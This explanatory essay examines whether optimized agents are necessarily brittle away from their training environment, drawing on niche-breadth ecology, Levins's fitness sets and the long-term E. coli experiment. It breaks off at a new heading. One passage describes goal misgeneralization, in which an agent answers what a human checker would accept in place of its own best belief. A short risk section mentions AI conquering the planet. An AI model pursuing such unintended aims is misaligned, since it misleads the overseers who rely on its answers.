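# Whether highly optimized agents are necessarily brittle outside their home environment

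## What would it mean for an optimized agent to be brittle away from home?

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts in a way that depends on it. Examples include a bacterium that swims toward sugar, a chess program, and a language model that reads a customer's email and issues a refund. Optimization is a process that gradually changes an agent to score higher on some measure. Natural selection optimizes organisms without anyone choosing the measure, because variants that leave more offspring become more common. When engineers train a model, they choose what counts as success, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until success becomes more frequent. Ecologists and AI researchers have both asked what happens to an optimized agent when its surroundings change. It may fail because much of what it can do fits only the old conditions, or its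 abilities may still work in the new ones.

An agent's *home environment* is the range of conditions in which selection or training shaped it. For a fish, it might be one lake over thousands of generations. For an AI model, it is the training distribution, which consists of the examples or tasks used in training and how often each kind appeared. A *distribution shift* is a difference between those conditions and the ones the agent meets later.

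Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe an AI system that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. If temperatures in those reports average 10°C with a standard deviation of 5°C, then reports from hotter countries, averaging 20°C with a standard deviation of 4°C, are a distribution shift, though a mild one for an agent that only has to read off the number. A jammed wind gauge is harder to cope with, because every report then shows no wind, whatever the weather, and an answer that was right in training becomes wrong. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) uses the term covariate shift for a change that alters the inputs but not the right response to each, like the move to hotter countries. In a label shift, the answers change in frequency while each kind of case looks the same as before, as when flu becomes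 common in winter with its usual symptoms. The jammed gauge is neither a covariate shift nor a label shift.

In ecology, niche breadth is the diversity of resources an organism uses or of environments it tolerates (Carscadden, Emery and colleagues, 2020, *Niche Breadth*). A specialist, such as the koala, which eats little besides eucalyptus leaves, does well in few conditions, while a generalist, such as the brown rat, does well in many. These terms apply fairly easily to machines, though they can be ambiguous. Carscadden and colleagues note that a species can span a wide range of conditions because every individual tolerates a wide range, or because it consists of many local populations that each tolerate a narrow one. Similarly, a company that routes each request to one of fifty narrow models would look like a generalist from outside. Any comparison therefore has to make clear whether it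 scores the single model or the whole system.

### Three meanings of "brittle"

The word comes from materials science, where a brittle material absorbs little energy before it breaks. Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh, in *Brittle System Analysis*, carried it over to engineered systems whose performance falls suddenly and steeply once conditions pass their operating limits. For AI, *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* has a looser version, in which brittleness is any degradation of performance when inputs depart from the training distribution. Both definitions compare the agent with itself at home. In ordinary use, though, a complaint that some system is brittle tends to carry more than that. It may mean that optimization has made the system worse in unfamiliar conditions than it used to be, or that something less specialized would have coped better. These are separate claims, and each needs its own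 evidence:

- A *home drop* is a large fall from the agent's own score at home to its score away.
- A *net loss* is an away score below the one the agent had before optimization.
- A *loss to a rival* is an away score below that of a less specialized agent in the same conditions.

Some invented scores, out of 100, show how one of the claims can be true while another is false. A starting agent scores 50 at home and 35 away. Hard optimization for the home environment turns one copy into a specialist, and optimization across a wider range of conditions turns another into a generalist.

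| Agent | Home | Away | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Specialist | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| Generalist | 75 | 65 | 10 |

The specialist has by far the largest home drop, losing half its score when it leaves home. Yet it has no net loss, because it still beats the starting agent away from home by 10 points. Optimizing for home helped elsewhere too, just much less. The specialist does score 20 points below the generalist away from home. It is brittle if that means having a large home drop or doing worse than the generalist, but not if it means that optimization made the agent worse away from home. That would require an away score below 35, which is the starting agent's score. If the specialist scored 30, for example, a user who expected unfamiliar conditions would do better with the unoptimized agent.

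The drop is the easiest of these to measure and also to misread. It grows whenever an agent gains more at home than away, even if the agent improves in both environments. The specialist gained 40 points at home and 10 away, so its drop grew by 30 points. The drop also includes any difference in difficulty between the two environments. The starting agent already scores 15 points lower away than at home, and even the generalist scores 10 points lower, which suggests that the away conditions are harder.

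Biologists ran into the same problem with transplant experiments, in which they move organisms from each of several populations into the others' habitats. Kawecki and Ebert (2004), in *Conceptual issues in local adaptation*, distinguish two ways to read the results. The "home vs. away" test compares a population's success in its own habitat with its success elsewhere, and the "local vs. foreign" test compares natives with newcomers in one habitat. They treat the second test as decisive because natural selection acts on differences within a habitat, and because the first test confuses adaptation with habitat quality. A plant adapted to poor soil may grow better in rich soil than it did at home, and still lose out there to plants better suited to it. Kawecki and Ebert also note that biologists usually cannot compare a population with its own ancestors, which makes net loss hard to establish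 in the field. AI developers mostly can make the equivalent comparison, by keeping a copy of the model from before training.

Studies do not always compare an agent's scores outside its home environment before and after training. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that calls software tools, before and after further training on worked examples. In one test, a tool kept its familiar name but its description was changed to forbid its use. The original model scored 29.8 points lower than it had in familiar conditions, and after 800 steps of training the drop was 50.4 points. These drops alone don't show whether training also lowered the model's score on the changed test, because that depends on how much training raised its score in familiar conditions.

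Image recognition research has the cleanest set of measures. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compares two hypothetical models. When the images change, one falls from 80% accuracy to 75%, and the other from 90% to 76%. The second model's drop is nearly three times as large, but it is still slightly more accurate on the changed images. To separate these issues, the paper defines two quantities, using acc₁ for accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ for accuracy after the shift. *Relative robustness* is a modified model's acc₂ minus the acc₂ of the model it came from, so a negative value is a net loss. *Effective robustness* is acc₂ − β(acc₁), where β(acc₁) is the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard accuracy typically reach. This resembles the comparison with a rival, but the rival here is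 an average model of equal skill at home, whereas a generalist may have given up some skill at home to gain breadth.

The two quantities can give opposite results. Taori and colleagues tested models trained to resist tiny malicious changes to images, scoring each model on its worst frame in each run of nearly identical video frames. On one such dataset, these models were on average 6.7 percentage points more accurate than their standard accuracy predicted. But those built on one common network design were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the frames than the same network without this training. A reader given only the first figure would conclude that the models were robust, while one given only the second would conclude that the training had backfired.

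If brittleness means losing to a rival away from home, one AI agent avoids it only narrowly. *DarwinX* (2026) describes a procedure that evolves harnesses, the software around a language model that feeds it information and runs its tools. The score on the tasks used to drive the evolution rose from 50.5% to 100%. On 41 tasks the evolution had never touched, four specialist variants solved between 24 and 27, and a version merged from several variants solved 28. The merged version therefore has a home drop of almost 32 points but still beats every specialist, the closest by a single task. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer advantage in the game Minecraft. Its agent switches between kinds of action as needed, from broad commands to single mouse movements. The final stage of training covered only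 30 tasks, but across more than 800 the agent did better than agents confined to one kind of action. Those agents specialized in a kind of action rather than an environment, so the comparison is slightly different.

The specialist can still be the better choice even if it clearly loses to a rival away from home. Bush and colleagues value a system by weighting its performance inside and outside its limits by the probability of each. If *p* is the share of time spent at home, the invented scores give the specialist an average of 90*p* + 45(1 − *p*) and the generalist 75*p* + 65(1 − *p*). These are equal at *p* = 4/7, so an owner who expects home conditions more than about 57% of the time should pick the specialist. This assumes that a failure away from home does no more harm than the score reflects, but the failure of a bridge or an aircraft does much more.

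An agent may also be brittle in some unfamiliar environments but not in others. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained each model on mathematics problems of a single difficulty level, then tested it on all five levels. Models trained on hard problems did well on easy ones, but models trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones. Their average scores across the five levels were nearly identical. A claim of brittleness therefore has to specify the conditions away from home as well as those at home, because an average may hide the difference.

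### Chance or an opponent, ability or aim

Conditions can change without anyone intending harm, as when fog settles on a road or a software company renames a function. An opponent can also search for conditions that make the agent fail, and the resulting failures are called *adversarial failures*. Roughly, the agent's average performance matters in the first case and its worst performance in the second. An agent that succeeds in 99 of 100 situations handles ordinary change very well, but an opponent who can find the hundredth and reproduce it at will can make the agent fail every time.

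Results about how agents handle opponents apply only partly to ordinary changes in their environment. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) explains that a network that withstands the worst small change of a given size to an image will also withstand random noise of the same size, so its resistance to attack is a lower bound on its resistance to noise. This bound no longer applies when natural changes do not resemble the attacks. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 image models and found that robustness to artificial changes, including malicious ones, often transferred little or not at all to natural changes.

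An agent that scores low away from home may have lost the ability to do the task, or it may still have the ability but be using it for something else. This is another ambiguity in the score, and it matters more as agents become more capable. Friedl and colleagues make the distinction precise by treating an agent as a map from each possible distribution shift to a policy, a rule for choosing actions. They call an agent *robustly capable* if its policy is the best possible one under every shift. In the jammed-gauge case, a robustly capable weather reporter that learns of the fault stops repeating "no wind" and infers the likely wind from the temperature, the rainfall and what it already knew. No real agent meets this standard everywhere. Most arguments about AI rely on a looser one, that the agent keeps most of its ability in the conditions it is likely to meet.

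Suppose somebody asks the reporter whether the sun was shining, which neither it nor its developers can observe directly. One agent might answer with its own best guess, and another with whatever a human checker would mark as correct. As long as the checkers are right, both earn full marks in training and their behaviour there is indistinguishable. Their answers diverge once the checkers can be wrong. The second agent is then fully competent at pursuing an aim nobody intended, a failure that researchers call *goal misgeneralization*. A test that records only wrong answers would not distinguish this failure from incompetence.

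### What "necessarily" demands

The claim that highly optimized agents are *necessarily* brittle means that strong optimization for one environment always produces brittleness outside it. Even a strong tendency would not establish this. If nine specialists in ten did badly away from home, the tenth would refute the claim, though the tendency would still be a useful rule of thumb. Kawecki and Ebert make the same distinction for organisms. Selection that differs from place to place should give each population an advantage at home if nothing interferes, but migration, chance and lack of genetic variation do interfere, so local adaptation "is not a necessary outcome".

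A counterexample to one meaning of brittleness may not refute another. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) describes a model trained in a customer-support environment by reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for the outcomes of its actions. After training, the model's score on Toolathlon, a set of quite different tasks such as grading coursework and managing the deployment of software on servers, rose from 18.8% to 25.6%. This refutes the claim that training in one environment must cause a net loss in others. It doesn't show whether the gap between the model's performance at home and elsewhere grew, or whether a model with broader training would have scored higher still. Someone who thinks brittleness is necessary could also answer that this model wasn't optimized hard enough for the damage to show, and the dispute would then be about how much optimization makes an agent "highly optimized".

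The choice of definitions can settle the question before any agent is tested. If "away" can mean anywhere at all, every agent is brittle, since even people do poorly at the bottom of the sea. If the home environment can be expanded afterward to include every place where the agent did well, no success can count against the claim that optimized agents are brittle. Customer support and server management, for example, could both be counted as part of a single home environment, office work. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* calls brittleness a "structural consequence" of a narrow system's design, but it defines a narrow system as one that copes with such changes only when humans step in. The conclusion follows from the definition, which leaves open which real systems are narrow. A meaningful test requires fixing the home environment, the away conditions and the meaning of "brittle" before seeing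 the results. Ecological theory gives reasons to expect that specialists are at some disadvantage elsewhere, and those reasons can be tested only on these terms.

### Why the answer matters for AI risk

Arguments about whether AI could cause serious harm often rest on one of two pictures. In one, a powerful system is dangerous but fragile. It is very good at what its training covered but prone to blunder in the wider world. *The Bullseye Framework: My Case Against AI Doom* predicts that generally capable AI will be flawed, especially at things it was never meant to do, such as conquering the planet. One reply is that developers may train many of the necessary skills anyway, including strategic planning and persuasion. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that an AI improving itself inside an isolated datacenter would get better at its own tests without getting better at much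 beyond the lab. In the other picture, the system remains highly capable outside its home environment. Reed cites the AI 2027 scenario as an example, which predicts that the full automation of coding will lead within a year to systems far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In either picture, how much ability a system loses outside its home environment is a poor guide to the danger, because a system that loses half its ability may still have enough left to do harm.

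## Why does ecological theory expect specialists to pay a price elsewhere?

Ecologists usually ask why specialists exist at all, rather than why they do badly elsewhere. A *Darwinian demon* is an imaginary organism that survives best and breeds fastest in every environment. If one existed, it would soon displace every other species. None has been found, and every known species has a limited niche breadth, so most ecologists have assumed that a species with a broader niche does less well in each environment within it. Sexton, Montiel and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution of Ecological Niche Breadth*, credit the ecologist Robert MacArthur with applying the proverb "jack of all trades, master of none" to this trade-off in 1972.

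The proverb describes a *cost of generalism*, the performance a generalist gives up in one environment compared with a specialist for it. Brittleness concerns the *cost of specialization*, the performance a specialist loses elsewhere by adapting to its home environment. If every organism had the same total ability across environments, any gain in one would require a loss in another, so each cost would imply the other. If total ability can vary, either cost can occur alone.

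### Levins's fitness sets

Richard Levins, an American ecologist, put the argument into mathematical form in the 1960s. He drew a graph on which every possible type of organism is a point. One axis shows its fitness in one environment (roughly, how many surviving offspring it leaves there), and the other shows its fitness in a second environment. These points make up the *fitness set*. A Darwinian demon would sit in the top right corner, but Levins assumed that no organism can get there. An organism on the outer edge of the set can improve in one environment only by getting worse in the other.

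Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, explains that the best point on the edge depends on how organisms encounter the two environments. Invented numbers can show why, for a case where the environments are equally common and the specialist's home is environment A.

| Organism | Fitness in A | Fitness in B | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
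| Good generalist | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Poor generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Suppose each individual meets both environments many times in its life, like a bird that feeds in woodland and meadow on the same day. Its successes and failures add up, so the type with the highest average fitness wins. The good generalist averages 0.7 and beats the specialist, which averages 0.6, while the poor generalist loses.

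Now suppose that whole generations alternate, with everyone living through a wet year and all their offspring through a dry one. Fitness then multiplies across generations. If a fitness of 1.0 means ten surviving offspring, the specialist has ten offspring in the good year and each of those has two in the bad year, which makes 20 grandchildren. The poor generalist has 5 × 5 = 25, and the good one has 7 × 7 = 49. Fitness should therefore be averaged with the geometric mean, which for two generations is the square root of the product. This is √(1.0 × 0.2), or about 0.45, for the specialist and 0.5 for the poor generalist. Even the poor generalist now does better than the specialist, because a bad generation leaves fewer parents for every later one.

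More generally, let *p* be the home environment's share of the total, and let W₁ and W₂ be the fitnesses at home and away. The average is then *p*W₁ + (1 − *p*)W₂, and the geometric mean is W₁^*p* × W₂^(1−*p*). The specialist beats the good generalist only if *p* exceeds 62.5% when individuals meet both environments, or about 78% when generations alternate.

How well a generalist can do depends on how different the environments are. Suppose an organism's fitness is 1 at its best temperature and falls off on either side along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5°C. If two environments are 5°C apart, a generalist adapted to the midpoint has a fitness of 0.88 in both, while a specialist adapted to one of them averages 0.80 across the two. If they are 15°C apart, the generalist's fitness is only 0.32 in both, while the specialist averages 0.51. Biologists call the first case a weak trade-off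 and the second a strong one.

When the trade-off is strong and generations alternate between environments, a lineage can also do well by producing a mixture of specialists, which biologists call *bet-hedging*. If half the offspring suit environment A (1.0 and 0.2) and half suit environment B (0.2 and 1.0), the lineage has an average fitness of 0.6 in every generation, which beats the poor generalist but not the good one. *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty* (Donaldson-Matasci, Lachmann and Bergstrom, 2008) models bet-hedging in tadpoles living in ponds that may dry up. A tadpole that waits longer before turning into a frog grows larger, but it dies if the pond dries first. Up to 32 days, waiting helps in both wet and dry years. After that it helps in wet years and hurts in dry ones, and a mixture of tadpoles that change at 34 and 48 days can do better than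 tadpoles that all change at any single age in between. Tadpoles that change at 20 days could still do better in both kinds of year by waiting, so the trade-off begins only after the improvements that help in both have run out.

Levins obtained similar results from three different models and called this agreement "the intersection of independent lies". But agreement between models is weak evidence for an assumption they all share. Visher and Boots (2020) note in *The problem of mediocre generalists* that Levins assumed the trade-off without specifying its cause. His graph shows when specialization is advantageous if breadth reduces performance, but it gives no independent reason to think that breadth does so.

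The graph also leaves out competition, which Rueffler, Van Dooren and Metz (2006) include in *The Evolution of Resource Specialization through Frequency-Dependent and Frequency-Independent Mechanisms*. They model a consumer that eats two foods, each of which becomes scarcer as more of the population eats it. If the evolving trait is skill at catching food, even a strong trade-off can first lead the population toward the generalist and then split it into two specialists. If the trait is efficiency at turning food into offspring, Levins's original prediction holds.

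### Limited resources

The most intuitive reason to expect specialists to do worse in other environments is that organisms have limited energy, time and tissue. Energy that a plant uses to grow deep roots for dry years is not available for growing leaves in wet ones. Ecologists call this the *principle of allocation*.

Biologists often picture this tradeoff with a *thermal performance curve*, which plots how well an animal performs, such as how fast it sprints, against its body temperature. They usually assume that the area under the curve is fixed, so a taller curve must also be narrower. In a simple triangular version, a specialist's performance might peak at 10 and reach zero 10°C to either side, while a generalist's peaks at 5 and reaches zero 20°C to either side. Both triangles have an area of 100. The specialist performs better within about 7°C of their shared peak, beyond which the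 generalist does.

One of Levins's models also assumes a fixed total. If each individual meets every condition, it is best to put the whole total into the most common condition. If conditions change between generations, it is best to divide the total in proportion to how often each condition occurs, so a lineage that has warm years 70% of the time should put 70% of its total into warmth.

Real animals do not always show this trade-off. Huey and Hertz (1984), in *Is a Jack-of-All-Temperatures a Master of None?*, compared the sprint speeds of individual lizards from five Israeli populations at seven body temperatures between 18°C and 42°C, after correcting for body size. The lizards' rankings stayed much the same across temperatures, whereas if each had the same total area under its performance curve, the fastest at one temperature should have been among the slower ones at others. On a scale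 from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings at every temperature), the five populations scored between 0.69 and 0.85, and between 0.83 and 0.99 within the temperatures at which the lizards are active in nature. Published growth rates of amoebae showed a similar pattern.

A trade-off could still exist in each lizard. Richer households spend more on both housing and food, even though any one household that spends more on housing has less left for food. Similarly, healthy lizards may be faster at every temperature, which would hide each one's trade-off. Huey and Hertz consider this possible for the lizards but unlikely for the amoebae, since those measurements came from whole clones rather than single individuals. The trade-off might also involve something they did not measure, such as endurance. Sexton and colleagues report that salt tolerance in water fleas does no harm in fresh water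 but may weaken their response to predators. Or there may be no trade-off, since longer legs could help a lizard run faster whether it is warm or cold. The fixed area is an assumption about an organism's budget, which varies between organisms.

### Genes with opposite effects

*Antagonistic pleiotropy* occurs when a genetic change helps in one environment and harms in another. For example, an enzyme flexible enough to work in the cold may lose its shape in the heat. More food would ease an energy shortage, but it would not stabilize this enzyme at high temperatures.

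If such genes were the main reason for specialization, insect families that grow well on one host plant should tend to grow poorly on another. Biologists test this by raising siblings on different plants and comparing their growth. In an influential 1988 review, Douglas Futuyma and Gabriel Moreno suspected that such trade-offs were too uncommon to explain specialization in general. Forister, Dyer and colleagues concluded in *Revisiting the evolution of ecological specialization, with emphasis on insect–plant interactions* (2012) that two decades of further work supported this suspicion. The correlations between growth on different plants were nearly always positive or indistinguishable from zero, and families differed in general vigour, as the lizards did.

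This evidence weakens the case for a universal trade-off more than the case for trade-offs in particular species. Many of the studies had little power to detect trade-offs. A few genes with strong opposite effects could prevent a perfect generalist from evolving, yet differences in vigour could hide those effects. Most studies also measured only young insects, although the disadvantage may appear in adults. Sexton and colleagues, reviewing a wider range of organisms five years later, found negative, positive and absent correlations between breadth and peak performance.

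### Abilities that decay from disuse

An organism can also lose an ability even when keeping it has no disadvantage. Mutations constantly damage genes, and natural selection removes the damage only if it reduces survival or reproduction. In an environment where an ability is never needed, mutations that harm it can spread by chance. Biologists call this *mutation accumulation*. *The Origins of Specialization* (Cooper, 2014) uses the blind cavefish to show how hard it is to reconstruct why an ability was lost. Its eyes may have disappeared because losing them was useful, or because selection no longer preserved them.

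Both processes may have occurred in the fruit fly *Drosophila sechellia*, which specializes on one host plant and has lost several genes for detecting bitter tastes. Forister and colleagues suggest that some of these genes may once have repelled the fly's ancestors from that plant, so losing them would have helped. Others may have warned against plants the fly no longer encounters, so losing them would have done no harm.

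The mechanisms should produce different patterns of loss. Under antagonistic pleiotropy, the same mutations cause the gain at home and the loss elsewhere, so losses should come early, when adaptation is fastest, and separate populations that adapt in the same way should lose the same abilities. Losses from reallocating a limited budget should follow the same pattern. Under mutation accumulation, losses should build up slowly and steadily, differ between populations, and come faster where the mutation rate is higher. In *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, Leiby and Marx (2014) compared the two explanations using differences in mutation rate among bacteria bred on glucose for 50,000 generations.

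Occasional exposure to other environments also affects trade-offs and decay from disuse differently. Suppose every individual spends a tenth of its life away from home. A mutation that raises fitness by 5% at home and lowers it by 20% elsewhere has an average effect of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = +2.5%, so it spreads anyway. Individuals would have to spend more than a fifth of their lives elsewhere to stop it, and the population would then forgo the 5% gain at home. But a mutation that has no effect at home and lowers fitness by 20% elsewhere has an average effect of −2%, and selection removes it from all but very small populations. A little exposure can therefore preserve an ability that would otherwise decay from disuse, without reducing performance at home, but it may do nothing to prevent a trade-off.

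### Mediocre generalists without a trade-off

Selection can remove mutations that are harmful in an environment only if the population encounters that environment often enough. A harmful mutation can spread by chance when it reduces its carriers' average fitness by about 1/*N* or less, where *N* is the population size. In a population of 10,000, that threshold is 0.01%. If a mutation reduces fitness by 1% in an environment the population encounters every tenth generation, the average reduction is 0.1%, and selection usually removes the mutation. If the population encounters the environment only once in a thousand generations, the average reduction is 0.001%, and the mutation can spread almost as if it were harmless.

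Tadeusz Kawecki and Michael Whitlock argued in the 1990s that generalists might be mediocre even if no gene involves a trade-off (summarized by Visher and Boots). When each generation lives in only one of several environments, a mutation that matters in just one of them is under selection only part of the time. Generalist populations therefore lose harmful mutations less reliably and gain useful ones more slowly than specialist populations do. A generalist could in principle match every specialist in that specialist's home environment, but it would not stay that good for long.

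A new mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction *s* escapes early extinction with a probability of roughly 2*s*. In a specialist, a mutation with a 2% advantage therefore has about a 4% chance. In a generalist that lives in ten equally common environments, a mutation with the same advantage in only one of them has an average advantage of 0.2% and about a 0.4% chance. If the generalist species is also ten times as numerous, ten times as many useful mutations arise, which offsets the lower chance. Even then, each mutation takes much longer to spread, so the generalist may fall behind when its environments keep changing, as they do for a parasite whose hosts are evolving resistance.

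This argument explains a disadvantage of generalism without requiring the specialist to have lost anything. James Fry, another evolutionary biologist, went further and showed that specialists can evolve when a mutation helps greatly in one environment and is neutral or slightly helpful in others, provided the organisms can choose where to live. The resulting specialist has a larger home drop than its ancestor but no net loss. Finding specialists in nature is therefore weak evidence that specialization made any of them worse elsewhere.

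### The same mechanisms in trained models

A model's closest equivalent to a limited energy budget is its *capacity*, which depends on its number of parameters, or adjustable numbers. Forister and colleagues describe the hypothesis that insects' small nervous systems can handle only so much information, which would explain why specialist insects choose host plants faster and better than generalists. A small model trained on everything could face the same problem. But developers can build a larger model, which raises the whole curve without changing its shape. And while a plant can't use the same energy to grow both roots and leaves, a model can use the same capacity for several skills. For example, what it learns about grammar helps it both translate and summarize.

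Levins's two ways of scoring an organism have counterparts in model training. A base model only predicts text, and its score depends on the logarithm of the probability it gave to each word that came next. The probabilities it gives to all possible next words must add up to one, so it scores best by matching the frequencies in the text, including those of rare words. Reinforcement learning usually maximizes average reward, so rare situations count only in proportion to how often they occur, and a total failure in one of them may barely affect the score.

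Antagonistic pleiotropy is fairly similar to *interference*, in which an adjustment that improves performance on one task worsens it on another because both rely on the same parameters. But mutations arise at random, whereas a training algorithm calculates each adjustment from examples. It can often find an adjustment that helps both tasks if the examples include both, but if they include only one, the calculation doesn't account for damage to the other.

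The comparison is weakest for mutation accumulation. Living things copy their genes with errors, but a computer copies a model's parameters exactly, so a model that answers no questions in French for ten years is still as good at French as before. It can lose the ability during further training, but the loss then comes from adjustments made for other tasks, which is closer to interference than to random decay. Developers can mix some of the old tasks into the new training, much as occasional selection maintains a trait. That can protect only abilities the model already has. A model that fails in a situation unlike anything in its training may never have had the ability it needs, unlike a cavefish, whose ancestors could see.

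## What happens to organisms bred for generations in one environment?

Experiments with microbes can measure net loss, which is rarely possible in the field. Bacteria can pass through several generations in a day, and frozen samples stay alive for decades. Researchers can therefore keep a population in one environment for thousands of generations, then thaw its ancestor and test the two side by side.

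### Twelve populations on glucose

The longest experiment of this sort began in 1988, when the American biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from almost identical cells. Their only usable food is the sugar glucose, which they receive once a day. According to *The Forever Experiment*, a colleague's recollection, Lenski chose twelve because his flask-swirling machine could hold no more. The populations have now passed 80,000 generations.

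By generation 20,000, the bacteria's fitness on glucose had risen by about 70%, measured in direct competition with their ancestor. Most of the improvement came early. Between generations 15,000 and 20,000, the populations improved about a tenth as fast as in the first 5,000.

This slowdown helps distinguish antagonistic pleiotropy, which should cause early losses shared by most populations, from mutation accumulation, which should cause slow, scattered losses. Three populations also happened to lose part of their ability to repair DNA copying errors within the first 8,500 generations, which raised their mutation rates about a hundredfold and allowed a further test. If unused abilities were simply decaying as mutations accumulated, these *mutators* should have lost far more of them than the other populations.

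Cooper (2000), in *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli*, asked whether adapting to one environment necessarily causes losses in others. He tested the bacteria on 95 foods, using a dye that changes as cells respire, and got usable results for 64. The populations as a group had become worse on nine foods by generation 2,000 and on 16 by generation 10,000, with no further increase over the next 10,000 generations. The losses occurred early and were shared across populations, as antagonistic pleiotropy predicts.

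The mutators did not do significantly worse than the other populations, which surprised Cooper. He estimated that over 10,000 generations an ordinary population would pick up by chance about one mutation that was harmless on glucose but damaged another ability the dye could detect. The three mutators should have picked up between 15 and 76 each. Either truly harmless mutations were rarer than he had assumed, or the dye did not detect small losses. He and Lenski published the central analysis in *Nature* the same year and concluded that antagonistic pleiotropy had caused most of the damage.

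Cooper traced the loss of the ability to use ribose, another sugar, to mutations that deleted part of the genes for using it. All twelve populations had lost this ability by generation 2,000. The mutations occurred unusually often, and they also gave the bacteria a small advantage on glucose. In this case, at least, the same genetic change that helped the bacteria in their home environment harmed them elsewhere.

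### Measuring growth instead of respiration

When Leiby and Marx repeated the dye test on bacteria from generations 20,000 and 50,000, the bacteria appeared to have become worse at using glucose. But competition experiments had shown them getting better at it for decades. Something was wrong with the test, so Leiby and Marx directly measured how fast the bacteria grew on each food, in well-mixed liquid like that of the original experiment.

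Respiration and growth rate were only weakly related. In 156 of 702 combinations of strain and food, the bacteria respired but did not grow, and in 11 they grew without measurable respiration. Even among the remaining combinations, respiration accounted for only 18% of the variation in growth rate.

Specialization looked very different when measured by growth rate. The table counts each strain separately on each food, and gains and losses are relative to the ancestor's growth rate.

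| Strains | Gains by 20,000 generations | Losses by 20,000 | Gains by 50,000 | Losses by 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mutation rate | 118 | 58 | 80 | 52 |
| Mutators | 47 | 41 | 39 | 115 |
| All | 165 | 99 | 119 | 167 |

After 20,000 generations on glucose alone, the bacteria had improved on other foods more often than they had declined. By generation 50,000, losses outnumbered gains, but only because of the mutators, which by then made up seven of the 13 strains tested. The share of losses rose from 47% to 75% among the mutators, but only from 33% to 39% among the other strains. Five of the seven mutators had become worse on almost every food except glucose. Of the other two, one had become a mutator late, and the other lived partly on the remains of dead cells, so selection was still maintaining its ability to use other foods.

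Using a different measure reversed the conclusion because of how the dye test failed. The evolved bacteria seem to have become worse at changing the dye, whatever they were eating. A single change shared by all the populations would look like a loss on dozens of foods at once. These losses would appear early and in parallel, as antagonistic pleiotropy predicts, and could easily hide any difference between mutators and other strains. Cooper and Lenski reasoned soundly from the pattern to its cause, but the dye test produced much of the pattern.

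The new counts also have limits. Leiby and Marx mostly chose foods on which the earlier study had reported losses, which makes the number of gains more striking. This choice may not have biased the sample much, because respiration predicts growth poorly, but the counts still cannot show how the bacteria would fare on foods in general. The counts also ignore the size of each change, so a slight gain on one food cancels the complete loss of another. By generation 50,000, the mutators had stopped growing on a food in 61 cases, and the strains with ordinary mutation rates in 23. Gains were more common in the ordinary strains, but these might still have lost a particular ability that a user needed.

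Random mutations tend to make proteins less stable, but a slightly unstable protein often still works at lower temperatures. The bacteria had evolved at 37°C, and at 30°C the mutators could grow again in 35 of the 61 cases of complete loss, compared with 6 of 23 for the other strains. This suggests that many of the mutators' abilities had weakened rather than disappeared.

In a 2014 commentary on these results, Cooper accepted growth as the better measure and mutation accumulation as the cause of the mutators' late decline. He still held that antagonistic pleiotropy explained some early losses, and part of his evidence did not depend on the dye. For his dissertation, he had measured growth rates at nine temperatures. All the populations grew faster than their ancestor at moderate temperatures but more slowly at extreme ones. Most of the change came within the first 2,000 generations, too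 early for the slow accumulation of mutations to explain the losses.

Cooper also describes a test of one early strain from the experiment on many foods, in which its gains outnumbered its losses by 171 to 32. The 32 were losses only in the sense that the strain's advantage over its ancestor was smaller on those foods than on glucose, its home food. It was still no less fit than the ancestor on them.

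### Why unused abilities improved

Bacteria can get better at using foods they haven't been given for decades, partly because some mutations help with more than one food. For example, a change to the machinery that brings glucose into the cell can speed up the uptake of other sugars that enter the same way.

The home environment also contained more than glucose. The bacteria use up each day's glucose within a few hours and release acetate, which they can then eat. By generation 20,000, growth on acetate had improved more, and in more strains, than growth on any other food except glucose. Counting acetate as an unfamiliar food would exaggerate how well adaptation to glucose carries over to new conditions. Dead cells release other compounds, which may explain why several strains evolved the ability to grow promptly on succinate and malate, which their ancestor could use only after a long delay,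 if at all.

Leiby and Marx expected the bacteria's ability to grow on a food to last longer if the cell processes that food much like glucose. They used a computer model of the bacterium's metabolism to count the chemical reactions that differed between each food and glucose, but this number did not predict whether growth would improve or decline. Growth on sugars held up no better than growth on other foods. *Convergent genetic adaptation of Escherichia coli in minimal media* (2024) reports a similar result after only 300 generations. Bacteria that had adapted to glucose or galactose varied in how they grew on other sugars, and their growth on the sugar they had adapted to did not predict this variation. Similarity to the home environment, at least as biochemists would naturally measure it, poorly predicted where these organisms would fail.

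Growth rates also don't show how long bacteria take to switch foods. Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues (2023), in *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs*, found that bacteria that grow faster on glucose take longer to start growing on acetate once the glucose runs out. A strain can therefore evolve to grow faster on both foods but switch between them more slowly. This leaves an opening for a slower-growing type that switches quickly. *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community* (2023) notes that nine of the twelve populations split into two lineages that then lived side by side for tens of thousands of generations, rather than producing a single type that was best at everything, even though their flasks were supplied with only one food.

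### How often a helpful mutation does harm elsewhere

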